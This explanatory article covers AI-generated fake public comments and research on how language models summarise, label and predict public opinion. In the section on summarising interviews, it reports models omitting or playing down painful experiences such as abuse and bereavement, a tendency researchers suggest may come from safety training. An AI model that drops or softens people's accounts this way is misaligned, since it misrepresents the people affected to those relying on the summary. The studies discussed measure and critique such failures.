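In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received about 20,000 emails. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that journalists, advocates and officials later concluded that an AI platform may have helped generate the emails. Press reports in 2026 linked the emails to CiviClick, which sells software for advocacy campaigns.

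The agency became suspicious after examining the language and technical data of the emails. Staff then contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had written in. Five replied, and three said they had not.

Three denials among five replies justify an investigation, since nobody should submit comments in other people's names, but they are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false emails could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. People who discover that a stranger has used their name may also be especially keen to reply, which would make the share look too high. Invented addresses would have the opposite effect, because nobody could reply from them.

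The agency did not definitively conclude that AI had generated the emails. It told Planning Magazine that submissions are difficult to verify when a paid campaign automates them on people's behalf. An advocacy platform can be legitimate if people know what it is sending and agree to it. The denials suggest that some people hadn't agreed, which would be just as misleading if a person had written every email. It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Planning Magazine writes that they swayed the board's decision, but it cites no board member who changed sides because of them, and elsewhere it says only that many people believe the vote was affected.

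California state senator Christopher Cabaldon has proposed a law that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. It would specify that AI systems and other nonhuman entities are not members of the public. This would clearly exclude a program acting on its own, but agencies would still have to decide what to do about residents who use a chatbot to word their own objections.

### Eighteen million fake comments before ChatGPT

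By far the largest known case dates from 2017 and did not involve modern language models. The US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest, and received more than 22 million. In 2021, after a long investigation, the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

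Fake comments supported both sides. A campaign funded by broadband companies paid marketing firms to recruit supporters of repeal, and most of these firms made up people's consent. About 8.5 million comments were submitted under the names of people who had not agreed to them. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A 19-year-old college student submitted over 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, using software that invented names and addresses.

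The attorney general could establish far more than Maani and Gilmore or the California agency because investigators had legal powers to obtain company records. They could trace a comment to the firm that submitted it and check whether the person named had ever given permission, so they didn't have to infer from the wording whether the comment was genuine.

Researchers without those powers had to work from the text of the comments. In 2018, Ryan Singel of Stanford University excluded form letters and other duplicates, examined the remaining 800,000 or so unique comments, and found that about 99.7% opposed repeal. This is good evidence about the people who wrote their own comments, but it leaves out everyone who sincerely signed a form letter. The method would also be much less reliable now, because a language model can make every fake comment unique.

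Agencies can make forgery harder by limiting submissions from each internet address or adding tests that software struggles to pass. Azzurra Moores of the British think tank Demos warns that every such barrier makes it harder for real people to take part. Planners quoted by Planning Magazine prefer light checks, such as asking for a ZIP code. A ZIP code check would not have stopped the broadband campaign, whose marketing firms had the names and addresses of millions of real people.

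## Controlled experiments on how models summarise a known set of opinions

A language model can omit or distort opinions when summarising a corpus, even if every post is genuine and none are missing. To study this step, researchers give models previously collected texts and compare the summaries with the originals.

### How a model turns many posts into a paragraph

If a model can take in all the posts at once, an analyst can put them in one prompt. Otherwise, a program can split them into batches, have the model summarise each batch, and then have it summarise the summaries.

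When a model is given all the posts in one long prompt, it leaves out opinions mainly because the summary is short. A 200-word summary of 1,000 posts has one word for every five posts, so the model has to merge similar points and omit others.

When a model summarises posts in batches, it can lose an opinion either when it summarises each batch or when it merges the summaries. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts about the road charge mention carers who drive into town to look after disabled relatives. A program shuffles the posts into 20 batches of 50, so each batch has one such post on average. If the model includes only points that at least three posts in a batch make, typically just one or two of the 20 batch summaries will mention the carers. The model may well then drop them when it merges the summaries.

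Batching can also make a complaint look more common than it is. If three posts in every batch object to the new road signs, all 20 batch summaries might mention the objection. The final summary could then present it as nearly universal, although only 6% of posts raised it. Passing counts from each stage to the next would help, as long as the model counts correctly.

### Ten questions, 750 summaries and 18 models

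*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced one of the most thorough tests, a collection of opinions and ratings called DeliberationBank. Five of its ten questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and the other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) wrote 750 summaries from sets of opinions of various sizes. Six people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and compared it with another summary of opinions on the same question, which produced 4,500 annotations. The raters had not written the opinions being summarised, so a low rating could mean either that the model had left out a rater's view or that nobody in the original group had expressed that view.

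The researchers then trained a small model on the ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models, this time against the opinions those models had read. Its scores correlated only at about 0.48 with people's ratings, so small differences between the models' scores deserve little weight.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.615 |
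| Claude Opus 4 | 0.614 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 |
| Grok 4 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (the lowest) | 0.550 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, but the researchers' scaling places a human rating of 3 at 0.5 and a rating of 5 at 0.75. On the original five-point scale, the best model therefore scored about 4.0, and the worst, which has only 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored about 3.4. Either tiny models summarise opinions almost as well as large ones, or the scoring model does not reliably distinguish good summaries from mediocre ones.

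Average scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then stayed roughly level up to 300. The researchers interpret this to mean that models make poor use of larger sets. But the first 100 people may have already raised most of the arguments about tipping or smartphones, leaving little for the next 200 to add. A large consultation can receive tens of thousands of comments, far more than the test covered.

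Eleven of the 18 models scored higher on two-sided questions. Models also did better on topics where opinions were more concentrated. A question such as what people think of internet influencers attracts many unrelated answers, so a short summary has to leave more of them out.

The order of the opinions seems to matter little. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model summarise 500 and then 1,000 opinions on two topics, and checked whether the summaries represented earlier opinions better than later ones. They found no consistent pattern, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among the problems identified. In other studies, models favoured the start of their input, so shuffling the posts is still a sensible precaution.

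### How well the summaries covered minority opinions

To study minority opinions more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and those who said yes made up the minority group.

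Every model represented the minority group less well than the other respondents. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.6 and 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The researchers attribute the difference between the topics to the smaller share of minority responses on tariffs.

People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority. If some who answered yes held common views, the two groups would be more alike than intended, and the gap for true minorities could be larger.

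A second test avoided self-reports by using a program to pick out the opinions in each of the ten original sets that were least like the rest. The gap between these opinions and the others averaged 0.036 across topics and models, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Averages for individual models ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040, so switching models would barely have narrowed the gap.

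But the program chose these opinions because they were unusual, and any short summary would probably reflect unusual opinions less well. The random groups show that the gap wasn't due to chance, but not how much of it a better summary could have avoided. Human-written summaries of the same opinions would help to answer that, but DeliberationBank contains none.

### What a fair summary would include

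Researchers disagree about how much space each side should get in a summary. Suppose 90 residents comment on a road charge. Sixty oppose it, half because of the cost and half because it would hurt shops. The other thirty support it. Ten of them mention cleaner air, ten mention faster buses and ten mention safer streets. The summary can have up to six sentences, each making one point.

| Standard | Opposing sentences | Supporting sentences | Result |
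|---|---|---|---|
| Equal representation | 3 | 3 | The two sides look equally common |
| Proportional representation | 4 | 2 | Opponents' two points appear twice, and one of the supporters' points is missing |
| Equal Coverage | 2 | 3 | Every point appears once |

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2019) applied the first two standards to summaries of tweets and did not recommend one over the other. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed Equal Coverage because proportional representation ignores repetition. If hundreds of people make the same point, one sentence can cover them all.

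To measure Equal Coverage, Li and colleagues split the summary into simple statements and remove repeats. A program estimates the probability that each comment supports each statement. A group's coverage is the average of these probabilities over its comments. The final score is the average gap between each group's coverage and the coverage of all comments together, so a lower score means a fairer summary.

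In the five-sentence summary, every comment supports one of the five sentences, so coverage is 20% for both sides and the score is a perfect 0. The proportional summary has four statements, not counting repeats. Each opponent's comment supports one of the four, so opponents' coverage is 25%. Only two-thirds of supporters' comments support any of them, so supporters' coverage is about 17%. Coverage of all 90 comments is about 22%. The two sides differ from that figure by 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points, and the score is the average of these gaps, 0.042.

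People seem to prefer Equal Coverage to proportional representation, though the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues chose 25 summaries of Amazon reviews for which the two measures gave conflicting results, then asked three people to judge each summary. The judgments agreed more with Equal Coverage for 17 summaries and with proportional representation for the other eight.

Equal Coverage has a serious weakness for reporting public opinion, because a summary can score perfectly without revealing that opponents outnumber supporters two to one. The test in *WARP* (2026) has the opposite priority, and its instructions to a judging model describe an answer as "misleading" if it gives a 10% minority and a 70% majority equal weight.

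*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a standard called balanced justified representation, which requires every opinion in a summary to stand for about the same number of people. Under this standard, a three-sentence summary of the 90 comments could give one sentence to cost, one to shops and one to all 30 supporters. This would preserve the two-to-one ratio but squeeze the supporters' three reasons into one sentence.

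The standards conflict partly because they use the amount of text given to an opinion to show how common it is. A summary can state the numbers instead: "Sixty of the 90 comments oppose the charge, citing its cost and the effect on shops. The other 30 support it, citing cleaner air, faster buses and safer streets." Readers would learn both the balance of opinion and all five reasons.

Summaries can look fair on average and still consistently favour one group. If a council's summaries favour opponents of one plan and supporters of the next, the errors may even out, but they won't if the summaries always favour opponents. Li and colleagues therefore also measure *Coverage Parity*, which checks whether a model favours the same group across many summaries.

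### Which groups came out ahead

Summaries of posts were skewed before language models began writing them. Dash and colleagues tested eight older programs that each built a summary by choosing 50 tweets from a larger set. They found that tweet quality was similar across the groups, so the programs weren't simply filtering out bad writing.

Women wrote 56% of the tweets in a set about the #MeToo movement. They wrote 68% of the tweets selected by one summarisation program, LexRank, and 40% of those selected by another, LSA. Most of the women's tweets supported the movement, whereas many of the men's criticised its side effects, so the choice of program could have made the conversation look much more or less supportive.

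The summaries didn't always favour the larger side. In a set of tweets about the 2016 American presidential election, 62% were pro-Republican, 31% were pro-Democratic and 7% were neutral. SumBasic, another of the programs, chose 27 pro-Republican tweets, 23 pro-Democratic ones and no neutral ones. It selected 2.1% of the pro-Republican tweets and 3.5% of the pro-Democratic ones. Dash and colleagues applied a rule from American employment practice, which treats a group as under-represented if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's selection rate. The pro-Republican rate was 59% of the pro-Democratic rate, so pro-Republican tweets were under-represented by this rule.

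Li and colleagues tested 13 language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They balanced the test so that each group was in the majority equally often. The table shows which groups had the highest and lowest coverage.

| Texts | Most over-represented | Most under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative, by all 13 models | Positive, by 11 models |
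| Tweets with a political leaning | Left-leaning, by all 13 | Centrist, by all 13 |
| News articles with a political leaning | Right-leaning, by 10 | Left-leaning, by all 13 |
| Tweets for or against something | Supportive, by all 13 | Opposed, by all 13 |
| News articles for or against something | Opposed, by all 13 | Supportive, by all 13 |

The slant reversed direction between tweets and news, so an analyst can't correct for it by assuming that a model leans left. The slant in the tweet summaries was also small, and no group's coverage differed from the average by more than about one percentage point.

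The make-up of the input had a larger effect. In Li and colleagues' detailed results for six models on Amazon reviews, the models tended to amplify whichever side was in the majority. When most of the reviews were negative, coverage of positive ones was 3 to 8 points below average. When most were positive, five of the six models under-represented negative ones, by up to 5 points.

In every dataset, a program that copied sentences at random scored at least as well on Equal Coverage as any of the 13 models. This is probably because a copied sentence usually matches only the text it came from. Coverage is then low for every group, so the gaps between them are small too. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing summaries that cover similar amounts of material.

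The models in these experiments summarised only eight reviews, 20 or 30 tweets, or four to eight news articles at a time. The tweets resemble the posts that analysts summarise, but a model given thousands of posts has to leave out far more.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models don't reliably write fairer summaries. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model summarised sets of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles about the same event.

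Huang and colleagues measured whether summaries used neutral language, represented the political leanings equally, and matched the proportions in the input. They also checked whether summaries mentioned the people and organisations in the articles and preserved the articles' sentiment towards the most prominent of them. Mid-sized models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, did better overall than the largest in each family, which had 27 to 72 billion. No family did best on every measure, partly because representing every side equally conflicts with matching an uneven input.

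The models tended to under-represent centrist views, as Li and colleagues had found with tweets. The order of the articles made no significant difference, which agrees with the DeliberationBank result. But programs rather than people judged the political leaning and sentiment of the summaries, and each article took its label from its publisher, so a left-wing article in a right-wing newspaper would have been mislabelled.

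News articles are also longer and more polished than posts, and each set contained fewer than 5,000 words. The results are a good reason to test models of several sizes on posts, but not to assume that a mid-sized model will be fairest.

Newer versions of most of these models are now available. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside the older Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium. The models labelled the stance of 1,260 comments on an American proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits, and described each comment's main argument in one or two words.

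All four models matched human labels of stance for about 93% to 96% of 150 sampled comments, but they described the arguments very differently. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each produced well over 200 different themes on average, compared with 162 for Llama and 137 for Mistral. When Najera and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, the two lists of themes from the same model shared about 13% of their labels. Lists from two different models shared about 3%. The true overlap in meaning must be higher, because the comparison required identical labels and would count "shop costs" and "retail costs" as different themes.

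The deepest disagreements disappeared when the models were given 17 categories written by experts. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories only hid them, because a comment that makes several arguments still has to go into one category. The models were sorting comments rather than writing summaries, but the result matters for any summary organised by theme. Two analysts could agree on how many people oppose the road charge but give the council different reasons for that opposition.

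Najera and colleagues also asked a person to label 40 comments, then revise the labels after seeing the models'. The revised labels often described an argument in a way that none of the four models had. Because only one person did this, it is hard to say whether the models missed something or that person reads comments unusually.

Models may be especially likely to leave out personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) found that when models wrote their own comments on proposed American regulations, 60% of their claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's. Only 0.8% of the models' claims described experiences. *DOCKET* warns that a summarising tool with the same tendency would give an agency a lawyer's view of every consultation. But a summariser works from real comments, so it may not show this tendency to the same degree.

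### Missing grief and softened anger

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) tested how models summarise personal experiences, using interviews in which 154 Americans described their lives. The interviews were private, so the researchers could use only models that ran on their own secure computers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three psychology researchers read eight interviews in full and rated the summaries.

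The reviewers repeatedly found that models left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and another summary described a father's murder matter-of-factly. A woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, but the summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid the subject.

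The paper prints a human-written summary of one woman's story next to one by Llama 3.1 8B. The human writer noted that the woman's parents had struggled financially, that her brothers had severe health problems, and that she didn't accept her first job because she felt too overwhelmed by the training. The model omitted all of this. It wrote that she "excelled" at work and listed gratitude and resilience among her themes. One pair of summaries can't show how people and models differ in general, but this pair shows how a mostly accurate summary can still misrepresent someone's experience.

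The summaries' faithfulness varied with the interviewee's race and gender. On a four-point scale, summaries by Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.3 for white interviewees versus 2.9 for Black interviewees, and 3.5 for women versus 2.7 for men. The reviewers saw racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. One summary turned a Black interviewee's account of having had few positive interactions with white people into "hatred for white people". The averages are uncertain because the study used only eight interviews.

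Each summary in this study covered one person, so the model had plenty of room to mention a death in the family. A summary of 1,000 posts may have to leave out a single bereavement. The greater concern is that a model could reduce many people's painful experiences of, for example, hospital care to "mixed experiences with staff".

Researchers have also measured how models change the emotion in social media posts, though not when summarising them. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit texts about climate change. For each text, the model wrote a reply and also continued the text as if it were the original author. A program then classified each text as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions.

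The models generally turned negative emotions into neutral or positive ones, and most of their texts were less emotionally intense than the originals. When Gemma continued Reddit texts, only 34% of its continuations of angry texts were angry, and 13% of its continuations of sad texts were sad. When it replied to the texts, more than half of its replies were neutral, whichever emotion the original expressed.

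Gemma didn't always soften the tone. Only 40% of neutral texts stayed neutral when it continued them, and it turned a considerable share of texts with other emotions into angry ones. This makes it harder to treat the 34% as a measure of softening, since the model changed the tone of most texts, whatever the original emotion. Some of these changes may be classifier errors.

The replies are weak evidence about summaries, because a calm answer to an angry post is often just polite. Continuing a post is closer to summarising it, but a summary describes the author's feelings rather than expressing them. "Residents are furious about the charge" reports anger accurately in a calm sentence. To test for softening in summaries, researchers would need to check whether readers can correctly judge from them how angry people were. Liu and Zhang's audit did examine real summaries, and it found a positive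 slant on Weibo.

### Choosing the posts before the model reads them

One way to improve a summary is to give the model fewer, carefully chosen posts. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* describes programs that label every post by sentiment, emotion, topic and, for election posts, the candidate it supports. The programs then select a small set with roughly the same mix as the whole corpus, favouring posts that contain many of the main topics' keywords.

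In one experiment, researchers had GPT-5 summarise either 20 carefully selected or 20 random X posts about the 2024 American election. They compared the results with what the model produced from the full corpus.

| 20 posts from X | Careful selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the topics in the full corpus (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.58–0.63 | 0.45 |
| Similarity to the summary of the full corpus | 0.83–0.84 | 0.75 |
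| Tokens the model had to read | about 1,050–1,080 | about 780 |

A full corpus from X could exceed 100,000 tokens. In such cases, careful selection cut the text by around 99%, which could also reduce quality problems caused by very long inputs.

But the test uses GPT-5's summary of the full corpus as the correct answer. If GPT-5 left out a minority opinion when it read everything, a summary of 20 posts would score better by leaving it out too. The results show that a small, carefully chosen set of posts can reproduce the full summary, but they don't show whether either summary is fair.

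Two of the three selection methods could exclude rare opinions, because they calculate how many posts each category should get and round to the nearest whole number. If 2% of posts are about carers and the program treats these as a separate topic, their share of 20 posts is 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the program would reject them all. An analyst who wanted to include rare opinions could reserve a place for each small group, then tell readers how common each opinion was in the full corpus.

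Dash and colleagues built selection programs that can reserve places in this way. The programs can meet several standards, including equal and proportional representation, and their summaries were about as good as those from existing programs. This approach depends on knowing which group each post belongs to. A program can usually infer which side of a debate a post takes, but it may not detect that the author is a carer.

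### Asking the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt is easier, but the results are less predictable. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt on a mid-sized model from each family. They told the model how to summarise fairly, asked it to act as a fair summariser, gave it detailed steps for representing different viewpoints, or supplied the publishers' political leanings.

The step-by-step prompt gave the most consistent results. The other prompts helped on some measures and hurt on others, depending on the model, and supplying the publishers' leanings made the summaries worse overall. The prompts barely changed how well the summaries preserved sentiment towards particular people and organisations. In all three model families, summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles with the prompts than without them, so a summary can become more politically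 balanced while leaving out more of the people involved.

Huang and colleagues also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries. This improved the balance between political leanings for Llama, made little difference for Qwen, and made Gemma worse on most measures.

Models may also interpret "fair" differently. Li and colleagues asked five models for an ordinary summary and then for one that fairly represented every group, without defining fairness. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral moved closer to Equal Coverage than to proportional representation. Gemma 2 27B and Claude 3 Haiku did the opposite. An analyst who wants a particular standard should therefore describe it in the prompt.

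Another method has the model work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions better, but it is less reliable with smaller ones, which may struggle to extract the frequencies.

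## Tests of models that count opinions or predict them from memory

An analyst can have a language model label each post as for, against or neither, instead of writing a summary, and then use an ordinary program to count the labels. Anyone who has the posts can check the count. The analyst can also ask the model what people think without supplying any posts, but the model then answers from what it learned in training, and the answer comes with nothing to check it against.

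### Labelling each post and counting

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, follows the usual steps. Two people read a sample of posts together and agreed on what made a post favourable, neutral or opposed. They labelled a set of posts by hand, and several open-source models labelled the same set. The researchers compared each model's labels with each person's, then grouped the posts and comments by stance for further analysis.

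If a council doubts that 40% of posts support its road charge, it can list the posts labelled as supportive, read a few dozen, fix any mistakes and count again. A sentence such as "many residents were supportive" doesn't come with such a list. Counting also makes the analyst decide in advance how to treat a post that supports the charge only if the buses improve. But a count gives only the balance of opinion, not the reasons for it.

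Recent models label stance well but not perfectly. Najera and colleagues found 93% to 96% agreement with human labels, but in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about the Israel–Gaza war, agreement was 87%. Only one person did the hand labelling, so the 87% measures agreement with that person's reading. The study lists sarcasm, irony, implicit criticism and mixed positions as cases where even trained people may disagree.

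The accuracy of a model's labels limits how wrong its count can be. When 13% of labels are wrong, the share in favour could be off by up to 13 points if every mistake goes the same way, or exactly right if the mistakes cancel out.

Evidence on sarcasm is thinner. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all with 7 billion parameters) decide whether each of 500 tweets was ironic. They scored between 0.62 and 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect. These models are well behind today's best, and the test did not measure whether they could work out what an ironic author supports.

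A model that does well in English may not do well in smaller languages. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) reviews evidence that models tend to reflect the cultural norms that dominate their English-language training data. An analyst working with Welsh or Slovene posts would need to test the model on hand-labelled posts in that language.

### Mistakes that lean one way

Random mistakes partly cancel out over many posts, but reading more posts does not correct a model's tendency to mistake opposition for neutrality. Kotte found this tendency in all three models when they labelled 280 tweets about abortion. Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion.

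| Share labelled "against" | Plain instructions | Instructions stressing safety and fairness | Instructions to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 37.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43.9% | 46.1% | 40.7% |

The models labelled too many tweets as neither for nor against. A report based on Zephyr's labels would have made a heavily one-sided conversation look moderate. No wording of the prompt fixed this for all three models.

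A correct total can also hide large errors. In another of Kotte's tests, 43% of the tweets were hate speech by the human labels, and Zephyr's total was also 43.0%. But Zephyr had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others:

43% × 68.4% + 57% × 23.9% = 43.0%

The two errors cancel out only at this mix of tweets. With the same error rates, Zephyr's estimate would be 33% if the true share of hate speech were 20%, and 51% if it were 60%, so a 40-point rise would look like an 18-point rise.

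Having several models vote may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) compared how recent models labelled tweets by American legislators as civil or uncivil. On average, both models in a pair mislabelled 52% of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 13%.

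### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

Analysts often want to compare groups, for example to see whether women's posts support the road charge more than men's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often labelling errors change the results of such comparisons. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published social science studies, using five to seven prompts per task. They then ran 2,361 comparisons twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion about whether there was a statistically significant difference.

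The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, the smallest models about 50%, and randomly assigned labels 53%. These rates give equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

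Baumann and colleagues call this problem "LLM hacking", after "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen by accident, but dishonest analysts can also easily use it to get the answer they want. In 94% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, this was still possible in about 70% of cases. A campaign could try a dozen combinations and publish only the most flattering result, and its method would look ordinary to readers. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that even academic researchers report their choice of model inconsistently.

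Accurate labels reduce the risk of wrong conclusions but don't remove it. In one task, some labels scored 96% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. This can happen when the errors are concentrated in one group. If a model mislabels 4% of posts and most of those are by women, women and men can appear to differ when they don't.

The 31% partly reflects a strict definition of a wrong conclusion. If a result is barely significant with human labels and barely misses significance with a model's labels, it counts as an error, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold but remained substantial far from it. The human labels were also imperfect, though Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Removing those texts probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

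Newer models haven't solved the problem. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's test, the human labels showed Republican legislators' tweets as less uncivil than Democrats', after accounting for gender and chamber of Congress. All ten combinations of model and prompt, including versions of GPT-5.5-mini and Gemma 4, showed the opposite, and eight of these results were statistically significant. An analyst who trusted the models because they agreed would have reached the wrong conclusion. RoBERTa, a much older kind of model that the researchers had trained on hand-labelled tweets, came close to the human result. The best newer models also came close to the human results on two other datasets, but an analyst can't know in advance whether the models will do as well on their own data.

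### Correcting a count with 500 hand labels

An analyst can measure the model's error and subtract it by having people label a random sample of the posts. Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts about the road charge, 40% of them as supportive. The analyst picks 500 of the 100,000 posts at random, and people label those without seeing the model's labels.

| | People: supports | People: doesn't support | Total |
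|---|---|---|---|
| Model: supports | 160 | 50 | 210 |
| Model: doesn't support | 20 | 270 | 290 |
| Total | 180 | 320 | 500 |

In this sample, the model finds 42% support and people find 36%, so the model overstates support by 6 points. The analyst subtracts that from the model's figure for all the posts:

corrected share = 40% − (42% − 36%) = 34%

The model found 42% support in the sample and 40% in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many supportive posts. The correction therefore lowers the 36% that people found by two points, to 34%.

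Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for averages and many other statistics. For averages, it is the same as a technique that survey statisticians already used, called the difference estimator. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors ÷ 500 + variance of the model's labels ÷ 100,000)

Each post scores +1 if the model wrongly labels it supportive, −1 if the model wrongly labels it not supportive, and 0 if the label is right. The variance of these scores is 70 ÷ 500 − 0.06², or about 0.136, which gives a margin of error of 3.3 points. The true share of supportive posts is therefore probably between about 31% and 37%.

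| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 40% | 0.3 points |
| 500 hand labels alone | 36% | 4.2 points |
| Model's labels with correction | 34% | 3.3 points |

The model's labels alone give the smallest margin of error only because the calculation ignores labelling mistakes. Without the model, people would have to label about 840 posts to reach a margin of 3.3 points, about 340 more than the 500 they label with it. Labelling a million posts with the model would barely reduce the margin further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 posts that people labelled.

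A less accurate model can make the estimate less precise than hand labels alone would. If the model had wrongly labeled 90 of the 500 posts as supportive and 60 as not supportive, the corrected estimate would still be 34%, but the margin would grow to 4.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable.

In 2023, Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed a related method called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, each of the 500 posts stands for 200 in the full set. The model counted 30 too many supportive posts in the sample, which corresponds to 6,000 posts, or 6% of the full set, so the estimate again falls from 40% to 34%. The method also lets the analyst sample some kinds of posts more heavily, such as those that mention carers. Every post must have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

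Both methods fail if people label whichever posts are easiest to find or read. An analyst who rewrites the prompt until the model matches the 500 hand labels also shouldn't use those labels to measure the model's error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the correction is valid only if the model's predictions are independent of the data used to check them.

Adding a model's labels to hand labels sometimes helps little. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections greatly reduced false findings but made analysts miss many more real differences. On average, 1,000 hand labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model's labels. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera hand-labelled a tenth of the legislators' tweets, the correction fixed the reversed result. But even with the best single model, the confidence interval was 20% wider than with the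 hand labels alone, and combining three models only narrowed it to the same width. A model is more likely to help when people can label very few posts.

The correction also can't fix mistakes that the people make, such as misreading sarcasm. And 500 posts may be too few to check a small group, since only about ten would come from a group that wrote 2% of the posts.

Most importantly, this method corrects errors in the labels but doesn't correct for who posted. The 34% estimates the share of *posts* that support the charge. In the first road-charge town, even perfect labels would give about 10%, not 60%.

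### Asking a model what people think

Models can also estimate opinion without reading any posts. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, then tried two ways of predicting each group's answers. In one, the model answered each question 20 times as if it were a member of the group. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

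In 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, asking the model for percentages worked better than having it play a member of the group. When it played a member, it often gave the same answer all 20 times, which made the group look unanimous.

Even the better method's estimate of a group's average answer was off by 14.7% of the response scale on average, equivalent to about 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. If a group were evenly split on such a question, asking seven or eight of its members at random would typically be about as accurate. Errors for different groups may partly cancel in a national total. The estimates were least accurate for conservatives, and race and gender made little difference to overall accuracy.

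GPT-4o-mini's training data may also have included some of the answers, since the survey came out in March 2023 and the data ran to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data included results for these particular groups, but they can't rule out summaries of the survey. They tested only one small model, and newer ones may do better.

*MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) tested 15 models on polls that users had posted on Reddit and Weibo. The collection has 3,918 polls, but half are translations of the other half. For each poll, the models predicted how the votes would divide among the options.

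| | Closeness to the real vote split (1 is perfect) | Correctly picked the most popular option |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split between options | 0.701 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 0.880 | 71% |
| o3 | 0.892 | 58% |
| Resampling the real votes | 0.972 | 96% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score but picked the wrong winner in about four polls out of ten. It could estimate the percentages closely and still write "most users think" about the wrong option. Western models did better on Reddit and Chinese models on Weibo. Translating the polls made little difference, which suggests the models lacked knowledge of the other platform's users rather than of their language.

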